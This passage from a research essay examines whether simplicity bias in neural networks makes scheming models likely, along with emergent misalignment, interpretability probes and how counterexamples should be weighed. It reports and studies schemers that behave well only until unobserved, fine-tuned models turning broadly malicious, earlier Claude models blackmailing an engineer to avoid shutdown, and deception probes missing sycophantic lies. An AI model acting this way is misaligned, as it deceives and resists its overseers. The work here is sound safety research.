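To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need models that learn about the same world from records with different origins. A simulation could provide these records. One group of models would learn from records made by simulated inhabitants, who see visible light, look at things about their own size and write down what matters to them. Another group would learn from randomly placed sensors that register heat and vibration at much larger and smaller scales. The researchers would train increasingly capable models in both groups and compare them on events that both kinds of record cover. The comparison would need large collections, small neighbourhoods and a correction for chance.

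Suppose that capable models within each group score 0.5 with one another. If the world causes the convergence, the score between groups should rise towards 0.5 as the models improve, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.45. If the training data causes it, the score between groups should stay near 0.1.

A low agreement score would mean little if one kind of record lacked the necessary information, since Huh and colleagues already accept that this limits agreement. In a simulation, the researchers know the true events and can check that both kinds of record contain enough information to recover them. They could also vary the models' goals separately from their data, because the Umwelt hypothesis gives both a role. They should decide in advance how capable the models must be. If the groups of models still disagreed in such a simple world, that would be strong evidence against the view that all capable minds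 arrive at one picture of reality.

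## Simplicity bias in arguments for and against scheming

Huh and colleagues argued that training's bias towards simple solutions is one reason to expect models to converge. Some alignment researchers argue from the same bias that training may well produce a schemer, a model that behaves well only until it can safely pursue some other goal, because a schemer's goal can be very simple. Optimists also rely on simplicity bias when they argue that the behaviour developers want is the simplest behaviour that fits the training data. Both arguments are forecasts, so they require the bias to hold in most training runs. Their proponents also have to show which outcome is simpler, and by how much.

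Some kind of bias is unavoidable, because training examples never determine what a network will do with new inputs. A network trained on the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10 or 37, and either would fit those numbers.

### Simple functions and random weights

The main formal version of simplicity bias measures simplicity by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function that always answers "no" has a very short program, while a function whose answers follow no pattern needs a program that lists them all. No method can calculate $K(f)$ in general, so researchers estimate it with compression software, much as the size of a zip file shows how repetitive a document is.

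Suppose we give a network random weights and see which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that the chance of getting $f$ obeys

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. When $a$ is 1, each extra bit halves the limit. Random typing gives the intuition. Someone who types zeros and ones at random has a one in 1,024 chance of producing a given ten-bit program, but only about a one in a million chance of producing a given 20-bit program.

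They tested this on a tiny network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so the network might compute any of $2^{128}$ functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Every function that appeared often was simple by their compression measure. They estimated by extrapolation that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern.

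The formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable. Trained networks also do not have random weights, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that training in this small system produced functions about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fitted the data.

They also showed why the strength of the bias matters. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the greater number of complex functions offsets their lower individual probability, and the network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity before it sees any data. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity $K + 100$ are together $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as functions of complexity $K$.

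To test this, Mingard and colleagues used a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial weights are larger. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. When the correct function was simple, the network with the strong bias did well and the one with the weaker bias did much worse, even though the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

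This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps explain why networks cope with new inputs at all. But the researchers expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

### Where the bias misleads, and where it disappears

A simple rule can be the wrong one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or a truck in the other. Either half was enough to classify the picture, but the networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the pictures reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

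In another of their datasets, the simplest feature could classify at most 95 per cent of examples correctly and the more complex ones could classify all of them, but the networks still relied on the simplest. The experiments measured simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs, not by program length. The datasets were also artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work showed such extreme bias on partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there.

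Whether a network favours simplicity depends on its design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured how complicated the resulting functions were. Networks that use ReLU, the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, nearly always computed simple functions, however deep they were. With some other rules, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complicated as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Two standard components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales activations), pushed networks towards simpler functions. Multiplying activations together, as attention layers do, pushed them towards more complicated ones. The number of neurons in a layer had no effect.

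Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for simple functions. With random weights, its output looks like white noise, and it can be trained but is practically useless. Not all neural networks favour simple functions, then, but the ones people choose to build generally do, including transformers with random weights. That is enough for a forecast about the models companies are likely to train.

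A larger problem with applying this evidence to scheming is that the experiments measure the simplicity of a whole function from inputs to outputs, while the argument for scheming depends on the simplicity of a goal inside a model.

### The argument from simple goals

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contains the best-known version of the argument. Hubinger asks what kinds of person would follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus would, because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther would, because he wants to find out what the Bible requires and do it. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer in this analogy, would do it only to stay out of hell, and he could care about anything else, such as mathematics. There is essentially one way to be Jesus, a few ways to be Luther and a huge number of ways to be Pascal.

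The version based on simplicity goes roughly as follows:

1. Training is demanding enough that only models that fully understand the intended goal, and act on it throughout training, score best.
2. A model with almost any long-term goal can meet that standard if it knows it is in training, because behaving well protects its chance of pursuing the goal later.
3. Such a model needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan as a model that truly has the intended goal, so the two differ only in their goals.
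4. The intended goal is complicated, while the simplest long-term goal is very simple.
5. Among models that score equally well, training favours the simplest.
6. So training will probably produce a schemer.

A pure counting version of the argument leaves out lines 4 and 5. In this version, a schemer is the more likely result because far more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour.

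Hubinger applies the argument to a world where similar training runs produce much the same model whatever route they take. He leans slightly towards thinking we live in that world, and offers a separate argument in case the route matters. He also describes a bias against schemers, which need extra computation to work out, each time, that good behaviour serves their hidden goal. If training favoured fast methods as strongly as simple ones, it would favour sincere models. Hubinger doubts this will help much, because networks only just large enough to fit their training data tend to do worst on new data, so developers have a reason to build larger ones.

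Line 3 is open to doubt. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that the schemer's extra reasoning may need extra parameters, which would offset some of those it saves on its goal. The line also assumes, like Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search, that a model's goal is a separate part that could be replaced. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, expect training to produce something more specialised, as critics of that plan did. They think that saying an AI has a goal just summarises its behaviour. Carlsmith answers that people do seem to represent some goals explicitly. For example, someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to be in New York has that goal in mind before they buy the ticket.

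### What ten bits would do

Suppose that all six lines are sound and that the simplest scheming goal is ten bits shorter than the intended one. Let $N_s$ and $N_i$ be the numbers of scheming and intended goals at those lengths, $\Delta$ the number of bits that scheming saves, and $a$ the strength of the bias. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{intended})}=\frac{N_s}{N_i}\times 2^{a\Delta}$$

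With one goal of each kind and a factor of two per bit, the odds are $2^{10}$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of scheming. The table gives the odds for a weaker bias, and for a different way of writing down goals that makes the scheming goal three bits longer than the intended one.

| Bits saved by scheming | Factor per bit | Odds of scheming | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
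| 10 | 1.07 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| −3 | 2 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| −3 | 1.07 | 0.8 to 1 | 45% |

The third row is a real possibility, because the length of a description depends on the language it's written in. The goal of having more gold is shorter than the goal of doing what the user meant in a language with a single symbol for "gold", but it could be longer in a language developed for describing conversations. Computer scientists usually ignore this problem because switching languages changes any program's length by at most some constant $c$, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But if each goal's length can change by up to $c$, a constant of six bits is enough to reverse a ten-bit advantage, and translation programs are usually thousands of bits long. Carlsmith raises the same worry and says it isn't clear when such constants matter. They hardly matter when probabilities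 vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but a ten-bit advantage is only about three orders of magnitude.

The number of goals also matters. If there were 1,000 scheming goals for every intended one, but each took ten more bits to describe, the odds would be about even. Someone who counts goals therefore also has to say how long their descriptions are, just as Mingard and colleagues had to weigh the number of complex functions against the improbability of each.

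Carlsmith tried to estimate how large the saving could be. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer can't save those parameters, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only on whatever marks a concept as the goal, which one can imagine as an address in a list of concepts. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an average address takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

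Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that a simpler method frees parameters for other work, and 50 freed parameters in a trillion would hardly improve a model's score. But if training halves a model's chances with every extra bit, as the formula for random weights suggests, a 50-bit difference would multiply the simpler model's odds by about $10^{15}$. So two people can agree on the length of every goal and still reach opposite conclusions about scheming. The experiments on tiny networks support a penalty per bit for whole functions, but they do not measure the penalty for goals inside a large model.

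Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", but he is also unsure how large that number is. If it is ten, a modest change to training might be enough, since developers would need to find roughly one good model in a thousand. If it is 10,000, they would have to redesign training altogether.

If the simplicity bias were strong enough for training to find the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with a goal as unrelated as "maximise hydrogen". Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. A defender of the simplicity argument could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt. But the intended goal is usually prominent in training too, so on this view a schemer's goal has less of an advantage in simplicity.

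### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope attack the counting version with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network learns its training examples but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit, and by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

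Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the functions that get the 992 training problems right get nearly all the others wrong, yet the network learned to add. Bad networks are not hard to find, either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data. The weights of these networks were quite close to those of good ones.

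Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probability it gives to scheming depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "the model schemes" and "it doesn't", the principle gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent. If we list goals one by one, the figure may be close to 100 per cent. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

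The parody refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. Mingard and colleagues simulated a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. It did as badly as the parody predicts, but real networks do not behave like it.

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count the weight settings that produce each kind of model, not the functions. This is a much better measure, and the parody does not work against it, because simple functions that work on new inputs take up a large share of the possible weights. But the reply also removes the reason to expect schemers. Listing many goals that a schemer could have is no longer evidence for scheming unless we also know how many weight settings lead to it, and we have no such estimate for a large model.

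Carlsmith prefers what he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that because there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer that scores well, the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some account of why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as good and been wrong.

In a reply to their essay, Carlsmith compares this with guessing where a man called Bob went to eat in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but that tells us little about where he eats. Similarly, learning that networks don't overfit might tell us little about their goals. It would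 tell us more if whatever prevents overfitting also worked against scheming.

Carlsmith points out that it is hard to say what that would be. A schemer does not overfit in the ordinary sense, since it performs well on test questions its developers hold back, and it pursues the same hidden goal before and after training. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must generalise the way people want because otherwise it would have no economic value. But a schemer would also be useful until it had a chance to act on its real goal, so a good commercial record is weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

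Despite the parody, the hazy argument therefore still gives someone who knows nothing about what training favours a reason not to dismiss scheming. It does not support a high probability, and almost any direct evidence about what training favours should outweigh it. The parody doesn't support a figure of 0.1 per cent either, because showing that an argument for scheming fails does not show that scheming is unlikely.

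Belrose and Pope's second parody targets the simplicity argument. In the parody, simplicity bias should favour overfitting because an overfitting network can compute something very simple outside its training set, such as always answering zero. This parody fails because the program must also cover the training examples. Memorising 992 sums at about 14 bits each takes some 14,000 bits, not counting the problems themselves, while a program for addition is short. Carlsmith makes the same objection without the arithmetic.

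Belrose and Pope's argument is stronger when it appeals to the measured biases of networks. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. A schemer is therefore complicated as a function from inputs to outputs, though it may be simple as a program with a short goal. The experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard, Teney and their colleagues all measured input–output functions, which favours Belrose and Pope. The advantage is limited, though, because language models learn plenty of abrupt distinctions, such as when one added "not" reverses the right answer to a question.

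### The same bias in hopeful arguments

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* depends on simplicity as much as Hubinger's talk does, since it relies on a concept of human values being easier for an AI to use than a detailed model of its judges. Hubinger is more hopeful when the training goal is simple. He guesses that a model trained only to predict text will not scheme, because prediction is simple enough for training to instil directly. Carlsmith's picture of goals as addresses also supports the hopeful side. If a model already understands "what the user asked for", making that its goal may take only a few more bits than any alternative.

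The results from Shah and colleagues could support either side. Suppose human raters approve of honest answers 95 per cent of the time and flattering answers every time. If honesty is the simpler rule, a network like theirs would stay honest even though flattery scores higher, as Wentworth hopes. If flattery is simpler, the network would flatter, and it might continue to do so even if the raters changed and honesty began to score higher. Better evidence that the bias is strong would make us more confident in both predictions, but it wouldn't show which rule is simpler.

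The objections about language and strength therefore apply to hopeful arguments as well as pessimistic ones. If "the intended behaviour is simplest" means only that people find it easy to describe, that is little evidence of which behaviour takes the fewest changes to a network's weights.

### Broad and narrow generalisation

Recent experiments show which of several rules a language model learns. In the best-known case, training GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

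A bias toward simplicity is a natural explanation. The training examples fit both the broad rule "be malicious" and the narrow rule "write insecure code, but otherwise behave normally". A model that has read about many villains may already represent a malicious character, so the broad rule only requires switching to that character. The narrow rule also requires a condition for when to switch. If that condition took five extra bits to specify, and each extra bit halved a rule's probability, the broad rule would be 32 times as likely as the narrow one.

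According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears even when fine-tuning can change the model only through a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest adjustment that the usual method allows. This finding fits the simplicity account well, because it means that a very small change to the weights can change behaviour broadly. To show that the broad rule is simpler, though, researchers also have to show that the narrow rule needs a larger change. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested, and cites evidence that the measured effect shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers.

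The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several ways to realign an affected model quickly. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), what looked like almost immediate realignment was largely a result of the lengths of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Narrow training still produced misalignment, but the effect was very sensitive to apparently minor features of the data, which a theory that compares only the meanings of two rules would not predict.

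Good behaviour does not reliably generalise in the same way. Earlier Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on cases close to the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looks much less like the test, cut the misbehaviour to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

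If training always preferred broad rules to narrow ones, the effects of the direct training would have spread as those of the insecure code did. Simplicity might still explain the difference. For a model that already behaves well in most situations, the simplest way to fit a few new cases may be to add an exception, while training on explanations of why an action is wrong may change something that many situations share. But this explanation comes after the result, and someone who had expected good behaviour to spread from the test cases could also have cited simplicity.

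Earlier training also affects which rule is simplest for a model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models are meant to behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports related work by Tice and colleagues, in which synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI might make them behave better.

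These findings resemble the change of language in the table. Some documents may give a model trained on them a short way to represent "act on these principles", so that it needs a smaller adjustment to adopt that goal than a model trained on other documents. That weakens any argument that a goal is simple for networks in general, whether the goal is hydrogen or helpfulness. It also gives developers some control, because they can try to make the intended goal the easiest to adopt before fine-tuning starts. The results don't refute Hubinger's picture of training as a search for the simplest fit, since the documents are also training data and different data may have a different simplest fit. But they do mean that working out which goal is simplest requires considering what the model was trained on.

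None of these experiments measures how often scheming arises. The models trained on insecure code misbehave openly, whereas a schemer would give good answers whenever it thought it was being tested. To use simplicity as evidence about scheming, researchers would need to choose a measure of simplicity in advance, such as the smallest change to a model's weights that produces each kind of goal. They could then build pairs of goals that fit the same training data, use the measure to predict which one a model will adopt, and check the prediction in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. If the measure predicted well across many pairs and several models, its predictions about scheming goals would be worth taking seriously, whether they made scheming look more or less likely.

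## What a counterexample refutes and what it leaves standing

Each of the six cases includes an exception to its underlying hypothesis. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. How much an exception matters depends on the content of the hypothesis, how researchers found the exception, and what the safety argument requires.

### All, most and some

The claim that every feature is a direction is false if even one feature is not a direction, however many others are. That counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that some features are directions, which requires only one feature to be a direction.

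Its effect on "most" depends on how researchers found it. Suppose two people disagree about whether 99 per cent of a model's features are directions or only 60 per cent. They pick one feature at random, and it is not a direction. That result is 40 times as likely if the lower figure is right, so it is strong evidence. Now suppose that someone searches through 1,000 features for an exception and finds one. If the lower figure is right, the search is certain to succeed for all practical purposes. If the higher figure is right, the chance of success is

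$$1-0.99^{1000}\approx 0.99996,$$

so the discovery hardly favours either side. Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching, which makes their result strong evidence against "all" and weak evidence against "most".

The strength of supporting examples also depends on which ones are sampled. Lee and colleagues describe tests of GloVe, an older system that represents each word as a list of numbers and solves puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" by adding and subtracting the lists. It got 75 per cent right on one collection of puzzles and less than 30 per cent on a larger one. Someone who had seen only the first result would have concluded that most such relations are linear.

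### What one exception costs

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of a model's lies, and researchers then discover a kind of lie that it always misses. If that kind makes up 2 per cent of the lies and the probe still catches 95 per cent of the rest, the true catch rate is 0.98 × 95, or about 93 per cent. Nobody would switch off the filter for that. (The calculation assumes that the model doesn't favour the lies that get through, as a model trying to avoid detection would.)

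A guarantee is much easier to refute. One feature that is not a direction is enough to refute the toy argument that a model has no concept of deception. Even if the feature has nothing to do with deception, it shows that the model can store a concept in a way the search would miss.

For a forecast, the number of exceptions matters. If someone predicts scheming because training usually finds the simplest goal, one training run that produces a complicated goal weakens the forecast only slightly, but ten such runs in a random sample of 20 would seriously weaken it.

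### Grading a counterexample

Four questions help to decide how seriously to take a counterexample:

1. Did someone build it by hand, or did it appear after ordinary training?
2. Is it in a toy network or a frontier model?
3. Does it concern anything relevant to safety?
4. Can researchers cheaply widen the method to include it?

A network built by hand to do something refutes the claim that no network could do it, but it is little evidence about what training usually produces. The table applies the questions to one counterexample from each case.

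| Case | Counterexample | Origin | Model | Relevant to safety? | Cheap to include? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every feature | Days of the week form a circle | Ordinary training | GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | No | Fairly: list planes as well as lines |
| A direction for deception | Truth probes miss sycophantic lies | Ordinary training | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes, given labelled examples |
| Natural abstractions | Two parcel-sorting programs share no categories | Imagined | Toy | No | Yes: limit the claim to more general minds |
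| Universality | About 1.3 per cent of neurons match across versions of GPT-2 | Ordinary training | Medium-sized GPT-2 | Indirectly | Partly: fit a map between the models |
| Convergence of large models | Language and vision models share few close neighbours in large collections | Ordinary training | Language and vision models | Indirectly | Only by giving up fine detail |
| Simplicity bias | A network has no preference for simple functions | Built by hand | Toy | No | Yes: limit the claim to designs in use |

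The failure on sycophantic lies is the most serious of the six because it appeared in a large chat model and involves a kind of dishonesty that users encounter. The repair also requires labelled examples, which don't exist for lies that nobody can stage.

The network with no preference for simple functions matters least, because no company would want to train one. The onion code would be much harder to accommodate, but it seems to be confined to small recurrent networks. The circle falls somewhere between these two.

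Someone defending the hypothesis that large models converge can keep it true by limiting it to broad categories. But aiming an AI at a human concept may require finer detail, and the limited hypothesis would then no longer support the safety argument.

None of the six comes from a frontier model. That is only slightly reassuring, because few researchers outside the leading companies can examine a frontier model's internals.

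### The Othello experiment

A famous apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis turned out to be consistent with it. It came from a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them, so one move can change the colour of discs far away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict legal next moves in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data consisted only of lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it,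 and that version did almost as well.

The researchers then tested whether the network's activations encoded the board. Linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Non-linear probes, which had an extra layer of neurons, were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. On an untrained network the non-linear probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so the low error rate did not come from the probes alone. When the researchers changed the activations until a non-linear probe's output showed one disc flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. They reasonably concluded from this evidence that the network had and used a non-linear representation of the board.

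In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes reaching a different conclusion after about 20 hours of work. The clue was a neuron that responded to D1 being white and E2 being black on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. The network predicts moves for both players, so its predictions depend on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

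A simplified example shows why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. Suppose one number in the activation encodes whose turn it is, and another encodes whether the disc on a certain square belongs to that player.

| Player to move | Disc | Turn | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |

If we plot these points, the black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two. No straight line separates them, so no weighted sum with a cut-off can label the colours correctly. A non-linear probe can multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. But to tell whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", a probe needs only the owner number.

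Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate for black and white, but at least 99 per cent accurate for "mine" and "yours" from the fourth layer on. The lowest colour score is no better than guessing the most likely colour for each square at each stage of the game (61.8 per cent). The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also did slightly better than the best non-linear probes for colour.

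The researchers also flipped discs by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Without this change, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. Adding the direction cut the average to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated non-linear method.

The board does not explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often identifies legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read correctly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that one-layer Othello networks contain a linearly readable board but don't use it to choose moves, while a four-layer network does. The Othello networks are toy models, though *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to designs such as Llama 2 and Mistral and found further evidence that they learn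 the board.

### When changing the feature is an excuse

Nanda kept the claim that features are directions and changed which feature the network was supposed to have. A defender could save almost any failed claim this way. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Nanda and colleagues ask whether this is a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. They admit that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

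The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the dishonest version of this move "monster-barring". His main example in *Proofs and Refutations* was the formula that, for solids with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A monster-barrer replies that the hollow cube is not a proper solid, and will say the same about the next exception. Lakatos thought it better to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it an explicit condition of the formula.

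The philosopher Karl Popper accepted changes to a theory only if they made it more open to refutation. The change in the Othello case meets that standard. If the network represents "mine" and "yours" as directions, adding those directions to its activations should change its moves predictably. A probe trained only on Black's turns should also work on White's turns once the researcher swaps its labels. Both predictions could have failed, but they largely held. The new labels also made sense independently of these results, since the network predicts moves for both players. According to Nanda, Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was reading an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

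Suppose a deception probe misses sycophantic lies and its builder replies that flattery isn't really deception. That reply could be a discovery if it led to a new prediction, for example that flattery has its own direction and that steering along it changes flattery but not other lies. If it implies only that the probe will miss the lies it has already missed, it is an excuse. Olah's broader definition of linearity is not an excuse, because it allows the circle of weekdays but still rules out the onion code.

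Even a good defense of a claim against a counterexample may not help a safety team. The Othello network had a linear representation of the board, but the first linear probes missed it because they used the wrong labels. If probes had missed a plan to deceive someone for the same reason, learning later that the plan was represented linearly would have been of little use.

### What else a failed probe tests

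The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If a probe fails to find a feature, the feature may not be a direction, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or labels, or trained the probe on too few examples.

Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. Proposing an unseen planet was reasonable both times, but only the first proposal led to a successful prediction.

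Researchers can check some of a probe's other assumptions separately. They can use the same procedure to look for a feature they already know is linear. If that fails too, the procedure is probably at fault. Running the probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did, guards against the opposite mistake of attributing the probe's own computation to the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers have introduced checks like this case by case, and argues that recognising them as statistical remedies would make them easier to apply consistently.

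Researchers can also decide in advance what counts as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. It credits this practice with three of the project's most useful results, because the thresholds made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". A researcher who sets a threshold can still change the feature afterwards, as Nanda did, but should present the change as a new hypothesis and test it on new data.

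### Claims too loose to fail

The claim that some features are directions is too vague for any counterexample to refute, which is why Lee and colleagues consider it the most difficult version to handle, despite its name. The models also keep changing. Physicists can gather evidence about the same universe for years, but developers may have replaced a language model by the time researchers have tested many of its features.

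*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's internal workings must be disprovable in principle before anyone can rely on it to correct the model. It finds that many current claims do not meet this standard.

A test can also be too loose. One popular test checks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm needs to store only whether the giver was named first or second, and then output the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on a second sentence in which the giver is named first. They take the part of the network's activation on that sentence that is supposed to store this fact and insert it into the activation for the first sentence. If the network uses the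 algorithm, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

To find the right part, researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. They replace some of the numbers for the first sentence with those for the second, then reverse the map:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1),\phi(h_2))\big)$$

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that features are directions. Someone who doubts that assumption might want to allow non-linear maps as well.

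Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes trivial. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, some map will match the network to any algorithm for the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
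3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable, though they accept that the second and third can fail in some settings. Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation still identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the network is credited with computation done by the map.

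In their experiments, they also dropped the fifth assumption. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task with names. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

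Researchers who allow only linear maps assume part of what they want to find out, and may miss information the network stores nonlinearly. But if they allow any map, a successful match is no evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow between these extremes.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that researchers could learn it from a limited number of examples. The learned map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. Testing a map on new kinds of input therefore catches at least some false matches.

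*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this problem to an older one in philosophy. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics replied that this condition is far too easy to satisfy if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

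Requiring a linear map solves only part of the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

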